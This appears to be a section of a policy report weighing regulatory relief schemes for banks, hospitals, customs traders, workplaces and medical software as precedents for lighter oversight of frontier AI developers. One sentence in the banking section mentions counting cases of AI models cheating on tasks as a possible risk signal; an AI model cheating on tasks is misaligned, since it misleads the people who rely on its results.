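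The Lown Institute, a health care think tank, defines community benefit narrowly. It compared 2,425 nonprofit hospitals' tax relief with their spending on financial assistance and community investment in 2021 and found that 80 percent gave back less than they received. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *10 hospitals, health systems where charity care lags behind tax breaks*, the institute left out medical education, research and losses on Medicaid patients because it did not consider them direct or meaningful benefits to the community. The American Hospital Association called the method flawed, according to Lagasse's *Nonprofit hospitals' charity care falling behind tax breaks, report shows*. The institute's later review, *Hospital Fair Share Spending*, covered 20 states over three years and put the share at 54 percent.

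Comparing nonprofit hospitals with for-profit ones avoids the problem of valuing the tax relief. One study described by the Congressional Research Service found that nonprofit hospitals spent $2.30 of every $100 in expenses on charity care, while for-profit hospitals spent $3.80. Another adjusted for size, location and whether the hospital trained doctors, and found no significant difference overall. Small nonprofits gave more than small for-profits, but large nonprofits gave less than large for-profits. Nonprofit status may still be associated with better care, as it is on average in nursing homes, but it does not reliably indicate how much free treatment a hospital provides.

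Hospital representatives told GAO that they need a flexible standard because communities' needs differ. The only hospital within hundreds of miles may justify its exemption just by staying open. A fixed quota could also lead hospitals to concentrate on activities that count toward it instead of those their patients need most. Texas nevertheless requires community benefits worth 5 percent of net patient revenue, including 4 percent for charity care.

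### What carries over to AI

The ban on distributing profits and the asset lock are the most useful parts of charity law for an AI regulator. A lawyer can find both in an organization's legal documents, and both are hard to undo because the founders have no right to vote themselves the assets. Public benefit corporation status is much easier to give up. xAI, for example, dropped Nevada's equivalent unnoticed.

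However, no frontier developer with investors could accept both rules in full. Anthropic and OpenAI raise money by selling shares, and shareholders expect profits and, if the company closes, a portion of its assets. The OpenAI Foundation is bound by charity law, but most of the company's shares went to others. A regulator could require a narrower lock, such as one that stops a foundation from selling or surrendering its right to appoint directors. Even a full asset lock would control where a lab's money goes, not which models it releases. It would remove one motive for taking risks but leave others, such as ambition or the wish to beat a rival.

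The duty to benefit the community is closer to what the AI proposal is meant to encourage, and it has been the hardest part of charity law to enforce. A benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against the public interest is at least as vague. If lighter regulation depended on that duty, an AI regulator would probably end up checking whether the company had published the right reports, much as the IRS checks hospitals' needs assessments.

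A charity that is exempt from income tax must still tell the government and the public how it spends its money. By contrast, several of the concessions an AI regulator could offer, such as requiring fewer audits or summaries, would reduce the information it needs to judge whether a company still deserves them. A regulator could more easily copy the rule that automatically revokes a charity's exemption after three years of missed filings. A developer could lose its relief if it failed to file a yearly statement of its ownership and voting rules, though three years would be far too long to wait in an industry that changes this quickly.

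A wrong approval does very different harm in the two systems. The short form allows an organization to take in at most $50,000 a year. Even if all of that were taxable profit, the 21 percent corporate tax would be $10,500. If 42 of every 100 approvals were wrong, the Treasury would lose at most $441,000 a year in income tax from those 42, plus the value of donors' deductions. Donors might also lose money to fraud. But the IRS can revoke an exemption retroactively and try to collect the unpaid tax.

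If a regulator wrongly grants an AI company lighter regulation, the public loses protection against harm rather than tax revenue. The mistake could cause no harm for years and then lead to many deaths, which revoking the relief would not reverse. The IRS has some reason to accept a high error rate among tiny charities in return for quick approvals, but a regulator of frontier developers would have to check each company's structure before granting relief and keep checking it afterwards.

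## Lighter supervision for well-rated banks

Small US banks can qualify for lighter supervision if government examiners inspect them from the inside and find them well run. A bank needs good ratings from its latest examination, whereas a new charity can get a tax exemption before it has done anything. Lighter supervision therefore depends on a bank's practices and record, and hardly at all on its corporate structure.

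### Ratings and examination cycles

Examiners sum up each full examination in a CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component from 1 (best) to 5, then give the bank a composite score on the same scale. They set the composite by judgment rather than by averaging, so one component can count for more than another. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) that the system covers more than 8,500 institutions and that the agencies keep the ratings highly confidential.

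The management component reflects how well directors and managers identify, measure, monitor and control the bank's risks. The FFIEC (2026), a council of US financial regulators that maintains CAMELS, noted in a May proposal that examiners are to give management "special consideration" under the existing rules. Its analysis suggested that management had influenced composite ratings more than any other component, particularly in recent years. The council also cited research showing that the existing ratings are more informative about a bank's chance of failure than its balance sheet alone.

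Management may soon count for less in the ratings. On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC announced final revisions that focus the ratings on factors with a material effect on a bank's finances. The May proposal would have dropped the "special consideration" and removed managers' responsiveness to auditors and supervisors from the factors examiners assess. It would also have generally reserved management scores of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create material financial risk. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objected that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. The FFIEC acknowledged that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect their rating, but expected the harm to be modest. Each agency must still adopt the changes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises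 national banks, will use the old system until then, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

An AI regulator would face a harder version of the same choice, because poor procedures at an AI lab might be the only warning before a serious accident. At a bank, poor procedures usually show up in the accounts eventually, so an examiner who ignores them will get another warning.

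A bank's rating affects how often examiners visit. The law normally requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, but small banks with good ratings can go 18 months. In September 2026, federal banking agencies raised the size limit for the longer cycle from $3 billion in assets to $6 billion (Federal Reserve, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026). Gayed (2026), in *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not*, reports the agencies' estimate that 188 more banks and savings associations may now qualify, for a total of 4,016, which is the large majority of US banks.

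The other conditions are older, and the OCC (2019) listed them after Congress had raised the limit to $3 billion. A bank needs composite and management ratings of 1 or 2 and enough capital to count as well capitalized. It must not be under a formal enforcement order or proceeding, or have come under new control in the past 12 months. Regulators still monitor the bank remotely between visits, and they can return to a shorter cycle whenever they think it necessary.

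Only the condition on changes of control concerns ownership, and under it, a new owner is a reason for more scrutiny. A similar rule for AI could suspend lighter regulation whenever a developer rearranges its voting rights, as Anthropic did when it listed its shares.

Regulators supervise larger banks more closely, but they have relaxed that supervision too. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, examines its largest banks continuously instead of at intervals. Its chairman, Travis Hill (2026), told the Senate that it had raised the usual threshold for continuous examination from $10 billion in assets to $30 billion. Banks between those sizes now get fewer reviews and dedicated examiners, but still more attention than smaller banks. In August the OCC and FDIC also told their examiners to concentrate on material financial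 risks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026).

### "Well managed" status

Good ratings also let a banking group do more. Under federal law, a company is "well managed" if it has a composite rating of 1 or 2, or the equivalent under another system, and at least a satisfactory rating for management if examiners give one. A holding company, which controls one or more banks, can choose to become a financial holding company if it and all its banks are well managed and well capitalized. It may then, for example, underwrite securities and buy certain financial companies without asking the Federal Reserve first.

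This reward leaves examinations in place, so the regulator can still check whether the company deserves it. Losing it may also slow a company's growth. According to a Federal Reserve notice in the Federal Register (2025), large firms' assets grew by about 3.5 percent in the year before they lost the status and 1.1 percent in the year after. Firms that always kept it grew by about 6.7 percent a year. The Federal Reserve cautions that the problems behind a downgrade could also have slowed growth. Still, the threat of losing the status gives well-managed firms a reason to behave, as demotion does in Harrington's model.

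The Federal Reserve uses a separate rating system for holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. It gives each of three components (capital, liquidity, and governance and controls) one of four grades: "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "Deficient-1" or "Deficient-2". Until January 2026, a company lost its well-managed status if it received a single deficient grade. Now it loses that status only if it receives two Deficient-1 grades or one Deficient-2.

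| Capital | Liquidity | Governance and controls | Old test | Test since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly meets | Broadly meets | Conditionally meets | Well managed | Well managed |
| Conditionally meets | Broadly meets | Deficient-1 | Not well managed | Well managed |
| Deficient-1 | Broadly meets | Deficient-1 | Not well managed | Not well managed |
| Broadly meets | Broadly meets | Deficient-2 | Not well managed | Not well managed |

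In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 companies in this system failed the old test. The Federal Reserve estimated that 10 would fail the new test if it counted only the holding companies' own ratings, and 14 if it also counted their subsidiary banks' ratings. The Federal Reserve argued that the old test had misjudged strong companies, since those that failed held more capital on average than those that passed. One commenter replied that the law treats capital and management as separate conditions because plenty of capital doesn't prove competent management.

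Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr voted against the change. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025), he pointed out that a company with capital weaknesses and serious deficiencies in cybersecurity, internal audit and controls on money laundering could now count as well managed. He also considered this unlawful, because the law requires a satisfactory management rating and he reads the governance grade as one.

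Nearly half of the companies were failing a test that controlled access to valuable privileges, and the Federal Reserve made the test easier. It may have been right that the old test was too strict. But a regulator that offers relief to a handful of AI developers should expect pressure to make its test easier if several of them fail.

### What happens when examiners come less often

Simple comparisons can make examinations look useless or even harmful, because regulators visit troubled banks more often. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing well-rated banks just above and below the size limit for the 18-month cycle. Those below the limit can wait 18 months for their next examination, while those above it must have one within 12.

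Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used this difference to study US commercial banks from 1994 to 2012. Congress and regulators had raised the asset limit from $100 million to $250 million and then $500 million, so Rezende and Wu could check whether the effect moved with the limit or came from something else about banks of a certain size. Crossing the limit changed the average time between examinations by about 100 days. This table shows the estimated effect of examining a bank 100 days sooner.

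| Measure | Change, in percentage points | Average over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of shareholders' equity | +1.68 | About 12% |
| Non-performing loans as a share of all loans | −0.64 | About 1% |
| Loans written off as a share of all loans | −0.09 | About 0.4% |
| Money set aside for loan losses as a share of all loans | −0.16 | About 0.4% |

Banks' margins on lending hardly changed, so Rezende and Wu think examiners raised profits by steering banks toward safer assets. These effects are surprisingly large for a change in how often banks were examined. They are also evidence against the premise that lighter supervision sacrifices little safety, because only banks that examiners had already judged sound could qualify for the longer cycle.

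The study covers only small banks. *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"* (Emmons 2012), which commented on an earlier draft, said that the draft provided no generalizable evidence about large US banks or other countries. Today's $6 billion limit is 12 times the highest limit in the study. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser 2020) looked at bigger banks. It compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more supervisory attention, with similar banks that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks with more attention held less risky loans and suffered less in industry downturns, but grew as fast and were as profitable.

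An office move in the 1980s unintentionally provided a harsher test of lighter supervision. A federal board supervised savings institutions, which mainly made home loans, through regional offices, and it ordered one office to move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 supervision employees left instead of moving, and two remaining field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions. The board struggled to hire replacements and sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks in 1986, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche.

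The rules stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from weaker supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the affected institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions. The extra risk-taking stopped once the outside examiners arrived, according to a 2017 version of the study.

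A regional slump could have produced a similar pattern, since the Texas economy suffered badly when oil prices fell. But in a 2018 version of the paper, otherwise similar institutions under a different supervisor showed none of these changes. The experiment exaggerates the effect of modest relief, because supervision almost disappeared and many savings institutions were already so close to insolvency that their owners had little to lose by gambling. It still shows that leaving the rules in place gives no protection if nobody checks whether companies follow them.

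### Capital relief for banks with their own risk models

Regulators have also rewarded banks for sophisticated risk management. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Basel II, an international agreement that regulators published in 2004, let banks calculate the capital needed for each loan using either a standard formula or, with their supervisor's approval, their own estimate of the chance of default. Regulators deliberately gave banks an incentive to adopt the second, more advanced method.

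The incentive could be large. For a €100 million loan to a big company, a bank needs about €7.4 million of capital if its model puts the yearly chance of default at 1 percent, but only about €5.6 million if the model puts it at 0.5 percent. These figures use the agreement's usual assumptions that the bank would lose 45 percent if the borrower defaulted and that the loan lasts two and a half years. Halving the estimated risk reduces the required capital by about a quarter, even if the borrower is just as likely to default.

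*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, examines German banks, which moved their loans to the new method in stages. The economists could therefore compare loans under the two methods within the same bank. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new method defaulted more often than loans under the standard one, yet needed less capital. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the models predicted.

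In 2017 regulators agreed to limit the models. Banks that use them will eventually have to hold at least 72.5 percent of the capital that the standard formulas would require. Regulators also set minimum values for some of the estimates and stopped banks from using their most advanced models for loans to large companies and other banks. The European Union began phasing in the 72.5 percent floor in 2025 and plans to finish in 2030.

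Letting an AI developer design its own safety tests would create a similar temptation to understate risk. German supervisors had approved the banks' models in advance, and the models still underestimated risk. Researchers discovered this by comparing the predictions with thousands of actual defaults. A developer that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe might never face such a comparison. A regulator could create an equivalent of the 72.5 percent floor by letting developers design most of their tests but requiring every developer to pass a common minimum set.

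### The SEC's investment-bank programme

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, offered to let the largest investment banks' brokerage subsidiaries use internal models to calculate how much capital they needed. The SEC expected this to reduce the subsidiaries' deductions for risk by about 40 percent on average. In return, the parent companies had to let the SEC supervise the whole group. The five large independent investment banks accepted: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

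By the end of September 2008, Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns had sold itself to a commercial bank, Merrill Lynch had agreed to do the same, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the agency's voluntary supervision programme that month, saying the crisis had shown that voluntary regulation does not work.

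It is doubtful that the bargain let the banks increase their borrowing from about 12 times their capital to more than 30 times, though many accounts blame it for this. The old limit on borrowing relative to capital applied to brokerage subsidiaries, not whole groups, and the largest brokerages already used a different standard. In 2009 GAO reported that it had examined four of the five groups, and that three of them had at least 28 dollars of assets for every dollar of equity in 1998, a higher ratio than in 2006.

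The case against the SEC's supervision is stronger. A 2008 report by the agency's inspector general found that Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. Staff had noticed warning signs, including the bank's heavy exposure to mortgage securities, but had not made it reduce the risk. SEC officials disputed some of the findings. The episode shows that a regulator can give up some protection in exchange for access to a company and then use that access poorly. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's idea of government observers on AI companies' boards carries the same risk. The episode does not show that relief caused the failures, especially as banks under compulsory supervision, such as Washington Mutual, failed in the same crisis.

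### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules had lightened requirements for banks of this size. The Federal Reserve's own review, which Barr led and published in April 2023, listed the bank's management first among the causes. It also cited supervisors' slowness to act and the weaker standards under the lighter rules. The review estimated that under the earlier rules, SVB would have fallen about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. It also reported that staff had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to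 gather more evidence before acting.

Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor and now its head of supervision, objected that the review was one board member's work and that her colleagues had not reviewed it before publication. She blamed poor management and poor supervision more than the lighter rules. Randal Quarles, who led supervision when the Federal Reserve wrote those rules, also denied that his policies were to blame. The liquidity estimates don't settle the dispute. A shortfall might have forced SVB to act earlier, but no bank is likely to hold enough cash to survive losing most of its deposits within two days.

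The ratings are clearer evidence. Examiners rated the governance of SVB's parent company satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, despite repeatedly finding weaknesses in its risk management. Its assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. That growth moved it into the Federal Reserve's system for large companies, but it didn't receive its first ratings under that system until August 2022. They included a Deficient-1 for governance and controls, and SVB lost its well-managed status seven months before it failed. By then it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

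Under the test in force since January 2026, a holding company with the same three grades would count as well managed, unless its subsidiary bank's ratings disqualified it. SVB got lighter rules mainly because of its size, so its failure is weak evidence about whether good governance deserves relief. But it shows that a favourable rating can long outlast the conditions that justified it when a company is growing fast, and frontier AI developers have grown much faster than SVB did.

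### What an AI regulator would lack

The largest US banks have government examiners assigned to them all year. Rezende and Wu estimate that federal supervision and related work take more than 10,000 people and $2 billion a year. The state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on developers' reports and, in Illinois, a yearly private audit. Proposals to regulate AI companies as entities would bring AI oversight closer to bank supervision, where examiners judge the whole institution, but would still require hiring and training examiners.

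Banks also produce constant evidence of how well they manage risk. Some borrowers miss payments every month, so an examiner can compare a bank's loan losses with its forecasts long before the bank is in danger. AI developers can count security breaches or cases of models cheating on tasks, but nobody knows how well those counts predict a catastrophe.

Economists could measure the harm from an extra 100 days between examinations because there are thousands of fairly similar banks. If an AI regulator relaxed inspections for two developers and one of them later had a serious accident, the regulator would have almost no way to tell whether the lighter inspections had caused it. The nearest equivalent in banking is the Federal Reserve's group of 36 large companies, and the Fed's governors still disagree about which of them should count as well managed.

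## Fewer inspections for trusted traders and safe workplaces

Customs and workplace-safety agencies inspect some companies less often, much as bank regulators examine well-rated banks less often. To qualify, a company volunteers to meet standards stricter than the law requires and lets officials see how it operates. Two other US schemes, one for industrial pollution and one for medical software, were based on a similar idea, but neither lasted.

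### How a company becomes a trusted trader

The US customs agency, now called Customs and Border Protection (CBP), started the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. The program lets officers concentrate on cargo from companies they know less about. According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), it had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, including importers, trucking companies, foreign manufacturers and customs brokers. Members accounted for more than 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal 2023.

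An applicant has to document how it meets CBP's minimum security criteria, which cover 12 areas and are mostly concrete. For example, it needs written procedures for issuing and controlling container seals, barriers around its storage yards, background screening for new employees and regular tests of its computer security. Sea carriers must also have outsiders audit their security at least five times a year on high-risk routes.

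CBP places members in three tiers. A company whose paperwork passes enters the first tier and gets benefits conditionally. CBP specialists should then visit it within a year, where practicable, and it moves to the second tier if they confirm that it meets the criteria. Companies that exceed the criteria enter the third tier. Each step up can lower the risk score CBP's computers give a company's shipments, which makes an inspection less likely. Members can also use faster lanes at ports and land borders. CBP must revalidate members at least every four years, and its officers can still examine any shipment.

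The European Union's counterpart is authorised economic operator (AEO) status. The European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme* describes two versions, one for simpler customs procedures and one for security, and a company can hold both. Both require a clean customs and tax record, good record keeping and financial solvency. The first also requires professional competence, and the second requires adequate security. HMRC, which runs a similar scheme in Britain, says its officers visit an applicant's premises before deciding. Companies with AEO status handle more than 80 percent of EU exports and about three-quarters of imports, according to The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023).

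Once one EU country grants trusted-trader status, all the others recognize it. This could tempt companies to apply wherever officials are most lenient, so the rules assign each applicant to a country, normally the one where it keeps its main customs accounts. American states would need a similar rule if they recognized one another's decisions about AI developers.

Regulators would be unwise to copy some of the European benefits. Customs officers normally warn a trusted trader when they have selected its goods for inspection, unless the warning could jeopardize the check. An AI developer given the same warning could change how its staff use an unreleased model before the inspectors arrived.

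### Whether trusted traders receive the benefits

In 2005 GAO criticized CBP for granting benefits before it had validated companies' security. CBP replied that it first checked importers' compliance history and any intelligence about them. GAO also found that the validations were too weak to confirm that companies followed the security measures they had described. In 2006 Congress wrote the three tiers and the deadlines for visits into law.

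In 2017 GAO found that CBP couldn't determine how much members benefited from the scheme, because of problems with its data on examinations, holds and processing times. CBP had advertised that importers in the scheme were four to six times less likely to face an examination. CBP's field offices also tracked validations without standard guidance from headquarters. CBP has since carried out GAO's recommendations on both problems.

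European traders have had mixed experiences too. The European Court of Auditors (2023) examined the AEO scheme, and Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says that common transit system is not correctly applied* reports that 60 percent of the members it surveyed had noticed fewer controls. In its reply, the European Commission (2023) acknowledged that some countries granted the benefits as the law requires, but that the position in others was less clear. It promised closer monitoring and cited a forthcoming study in which a large majority of members thought the benefits outweighed the costs.

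This uncertainty matters for the subsidy argument because a developer would be unlikely to accept an expensive corporate structure in exchange for relief it might not receive. An AI regulator with a handful of firms to oversee could at least state exactly which audits or filings each company may skip.

### How customs agencies respond to failures

CBP recorded about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain in fiscal years 2020 through 2024, two-thirds of them involving counterfeit goods or drugs. GAO found that CTPAT members, which are responsible for half of imports by value, were involved in only about 2,200 incidents, or 1 percent. That figure makes members' record look better than it is, because express delivery shipments, which include many small parcels, produced 81 percent of all incidents. Among the remaining incidents, members' share could be as high as 5 percent.

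CBP also finds fewer problems where it looks less often. Suppose one in every 1,000 containers carries drugs, whether or not the shipper is a member, and officers find the drugs whenever they examine one of those containers. If they examine 4 percent of non-members' containers and 1 percent of members', they will find drugs in 40 of every million non-member containers and 10 of every million member containers. Members would look four times safer even though both groups carry drugs at the same rate. An AI regulator that inspected trusted developers less often would have the same trouble interpreting their clean records.

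CBP's guidance requires staff to analyse every incident that involves a member. Staff completed 35 analyses in the five years, which is less than 2 percent of the number of incidents. CBP suspended or removed about a third of the 480 members involved, although its records of these decisions contain gaps and duplicates. The law allows but does not require CBP to suspend or remove members that do not meet requirements, and officials told GAO that they try to fix problems with a member first.

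One air carrier's history shows how lenient CBP could be. In September 2021 officers seized prescription medication from a shipment the airline was carrying, and staff recorded without explanation that they would not analyse the incident. The airline had 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and it had another 76 incidents by the end of September, including one on the day of its reinstatement. GAO found no further action by CBP against the airline in that period. The airline may not have been to blame for what its customers packed, which is what analysing the incidents was meant to determine.

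Harrington's model relies on demotion to make trusted companies comply, but demotion was slow and unpredictable in this program. CBP hadn't estimated how much staff time incidents would take, partly because officials did not expect members to have any. The security criteria also went without an update from 2001 until 2020, although the law has required a yearly review since 2006. GAO made six recommendations, including written criteria for when to suspend a member, and the Department of Homeland Security accepted them all.

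The European auditors found related weaknesses. A company can lose AEO status for serious or repeated infringements, but Agence Europe reports that countries disagreed about what counts as serious. Countries also failed to record all suspensions and revocations in the shared database. The Commission agreed to clarify the meaning of "serious" and has checked the database's quality since 2021. Its 2023 customs reform proposal would create a group of "Trust and Check" traders. Under the proposal, customs authorities should suspend any of these traders involved in fraud or serious infringements, according to Parltrack's *Establishing the Union Customs Code and the European Union Customs Authority*.

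### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, has run its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) since 1982. A worksite that joins is exempt from routine inspections, but OSHA still inspects it after a death, a serious accident or a worker's complaint.

GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) describes how a site qualifies. The site must have had a full safety management system in place for at least a year, covering leadership and worker involvement, hazard analysis, hazard control, and training. It must not be under enforcement action or have committed a wilful violation in the previous three years. Three to five OSHA staff then spend about four days there, interviewing workers and managers, checking injury records and walking through the site. OSHA visits sites in the top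 category, Star, again every three to five years.

A site also needs an injury rate that is low for its industry, but a site with an above-average rate can pass this test. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), OSHA compares a site's three-year rate with the highest of its industry's last three annual rates. If the industry's rates were 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 injuries per 100 workers, a site with a rate of 2.9 would pass, although the industry averaged 2.5.

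Two audits examined what OSHA did after deaths and serious violations at worksites. GAO looked at all 30 sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. The inspector general looked at 79 sites that OSHA had cited for serious violations between October 2008 and September 2012, following deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals.

| What happened to the site's status | Sites with deaths | Sites with serious violations |
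|---|---|---|
| No change, or none before the next scheduled review | 17 | 55 |
| Conditional status | 5 | 2 |
| Left the scheme or was about to | 5 | 22 |
| No decision yet | 3 | 0 |

A death doesn't prove that a site's safety system is bad, and OSHA's rules let regional officials decide whether the site stays in VPP. But the officials' VPP files contained no record of what they had done after any of the deaths. One site that stayed in had three fatal accidents in five years. Another kept its Star status after a death that led OSHA to cite it for ten violations, seven of them serious.

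OSHA was also slow to act on high injury rates. Its rules let a site exceed the industry's rate for three or four years before OSHA had to respond, and then gave the site two more years to improve. The inspector general found 157 sites with rates above their industry's average, about 9 percent of the total. OSHA replied that injury rates are only one measure and that the vast majority of its sites had exemplary systems. In May 2013 it began changing a site's status to "inactive" within ten days when a death or catastrophe leads to an inspection.

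The injury figures were unreliable. At 35 percent of the sites it could check, GAO found that the figures sites reported differed from those OSHA's reviewers had noted. One site had reported an injury rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7. Some workers told GAO that managers used the scheme's injury targets to pressure them not to report injuries. An AI regulator would create the same pressure if it withdrew relief from any developer that reported too many incidents. It would do better to penalize late or missing reports and judge the incidents separately.

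OSHA pointed out that injury rates at the scheme's member sites were about half their industries' averages. Low rates are a condition of entry, so this doesn't show that the scheme makes anyone safer. GAO noted that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the scheme. OSHA had given its regions yearly targets for recruiting new sites, and membership more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, to 2,174. Several regional administrators said they would struggle to expand the scheme further with the staff they had.

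To stretch its resources, OSHA borrows employees from member companies to help review applications and annual self-evaluations. It calls them the "backbone" of the scheme. Because the scheme covers thousands of sites, OSHA can find a reviewer who knows the industry and has no stake in the outcome. In frontier AI, however, most people with the right expertise work for the developer under review or for one of its few rivals.

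OSHA revised the scheme again in June 2026. Sites must now show seven elements of good safety management instead of four, including regular evaluation of their own programmes and coordination with contractors. J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026) reports that a new Elite level recognizes sites that have held Star status for at least 15 consecutive years. A regulator can learn more from a long record of good standing at a factory that changes slowly than at an AI developer that replaces its main product several times a year.

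### The EPA's Performance Track

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its National Environmental Performance Track in 2000. A facility could join if it had a good record of obeying environmental law and an environmental management system, meaning a formal procedure for finding and reducing its effects on the environment. It also had to promise measurable improvements beyond what the law required and report on them every year. Membership lasted three years and could be renewed.

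In return, the EPA praised members publicly and gave them low priority for routine inspections. A 2004 rule also eased their reporting requirements for some air pollutants and let them store hazardous waste for 180 days instead of 90. The scheme eventually had more than 500 members.

The EPA had presented the scheme's members as the country's top environmental performers. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who study regulation, used interviews and a survey of facilities to investigate who joined and why. In a 2014 study, they found that members stood out mainly for how much they valued outreach to government and their communities. They found no sound evidence that members performed better than similar facilities outside the scheme. The EPA had added up the improvements members reported, but it couldn't tell how many would have happened anyway.

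Spence's model could explain why the scheme may not have picked out the cleanest facilities. Applying was easiest for facilities that already had staff to write reports and meet officials, and those facilities weren't necessarily cleaner. An AI scheme built around published frameworks and stakeholder meetings could likewise attract the developers with the largest policy teams.

The EPA's inspector general reported in 2007 that only two of 30 sampled members had met all their improvement commitments. In December 2008 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a highly critical investigation of the scheme. Lisa Jackson, the new administration's EPA head, ended it a few months later. Its supporters had no credible comparison between members and other facilities, so they had little evidence to defend it with.

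### The FDA's precertification pilot

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closer than the other agencies to judging a company as a whole. It normally reviews medical devices one product at a time, which suits software badly because developers update it often. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily, to pilot a different approach called precertification.

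The FDA would first assess a company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. A company that passed would get a shorter review of its new software, or no review before release if the risk was low enough. It would then give the FDA data on how the software performed in use, so the agency could catch problems it had missed.

In its final report in September 2022, the FDA concluded that the approach could not go ahead without new legislation. The law required the agency to judge devices rather than developers, so during the pilot it had to fit precertification into an existing route for new types of low- and moderate-risk device. Too few products qualified for the FDA to test the idea properly. The agency also could not make the companies provide information that the law did not already require.

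When the FDA clears a new type of device through the existing route, it creates a category that other manufacturers can use to get similar products cleared. The FDA had no power to reserve that category for precertified companies, so a company with a poor safety culture could have benefited from a category created for a trusted one.

The other schemes had an easier legal path because they mainly changed how often officials inspect. An agency that can't inspect everyone already has to choose whom to inspect, and it can put trusted companies lower on its list. CTPAT operated for almost five years before Congress wrote it into law. The FDA wanted to change what a company must prove before selling a product, but a statute set those requirements. Most of the burdens on frontier developers are also statutory requirements, such as Illinois's yearly audit and California's transparency reports, so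 lawmakers would have to authorize any exemption.

### What the five schemes checked

| Scheme | What officials checked | How often | What happened after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTPAT | Security procedures, on paper and on site | Within about a year of entry, then at least every four years | Suspension or removal possible, but few full investigations |
| EU trusted traders | Compliance record, accounts, solvency, competence or security | Before approval, then through monitoring by national customs authorities | Suspension or revocation, with different national readings of "serious" |
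| OSHA's VPP | Safety management and injury rates | Before approval, then every three to five years for Star sites | Most cited sites kept their status |
| EPA's Performance Track | Environmental management, compliance record and promised improvements | At entry and renewal every three years, with visits to some members | Removal possible, but most sampled members had missed a commitment |
| FDA precertification | Development practices and safety culture | Appraisal during the pilot, with continuous data planned | The pilot ended before regular use |

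Every scheme examined companies' practices, and most also examined their records. None rewarded a company for having particular owners or a particular kind of board. OSHA comes closest, by requiring committed senior managers and having sites report major management changes, such as a new owner, in their yearly self-evaluations. A company can also earn a simpler way to bring its sites into VPP, but OSHA (2024) bases this on standardized safety programmes and internal screening of sites, not on who controls the company.

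The schemes are therefore precedents for relief based on practices that officials have checked in person. They are weaker evidence that such relief improves safety, because neither OSHA nor the EPA soundly compared members with similar companies that had not joined. CBP still lacks a plan that includes measures of whether CTPAT achieves its goals.

A defender of the AI proposal could reply that these agencies ignored corporate structure because they had better evidence. A customs officer can inspect a container seal, and a safety inspector can count injuries. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether a developer will avoid a catastrophe, so an AI regulator has more reason to consider indirect evidence, including who can remove the directors. But the FDA was in a similar position with software it had not yet seen, and it chose to appraise how companies worked.

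A regulator could also assess how a company uses its structure, as it would any other practice. A lawyer can confirm from documents that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has the authority to halt a release. An inspector could then check whether the committee received the test results before each release, how long it had to read them, and what the company did when a member objected.

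## Gaming and form-over-substance compliance

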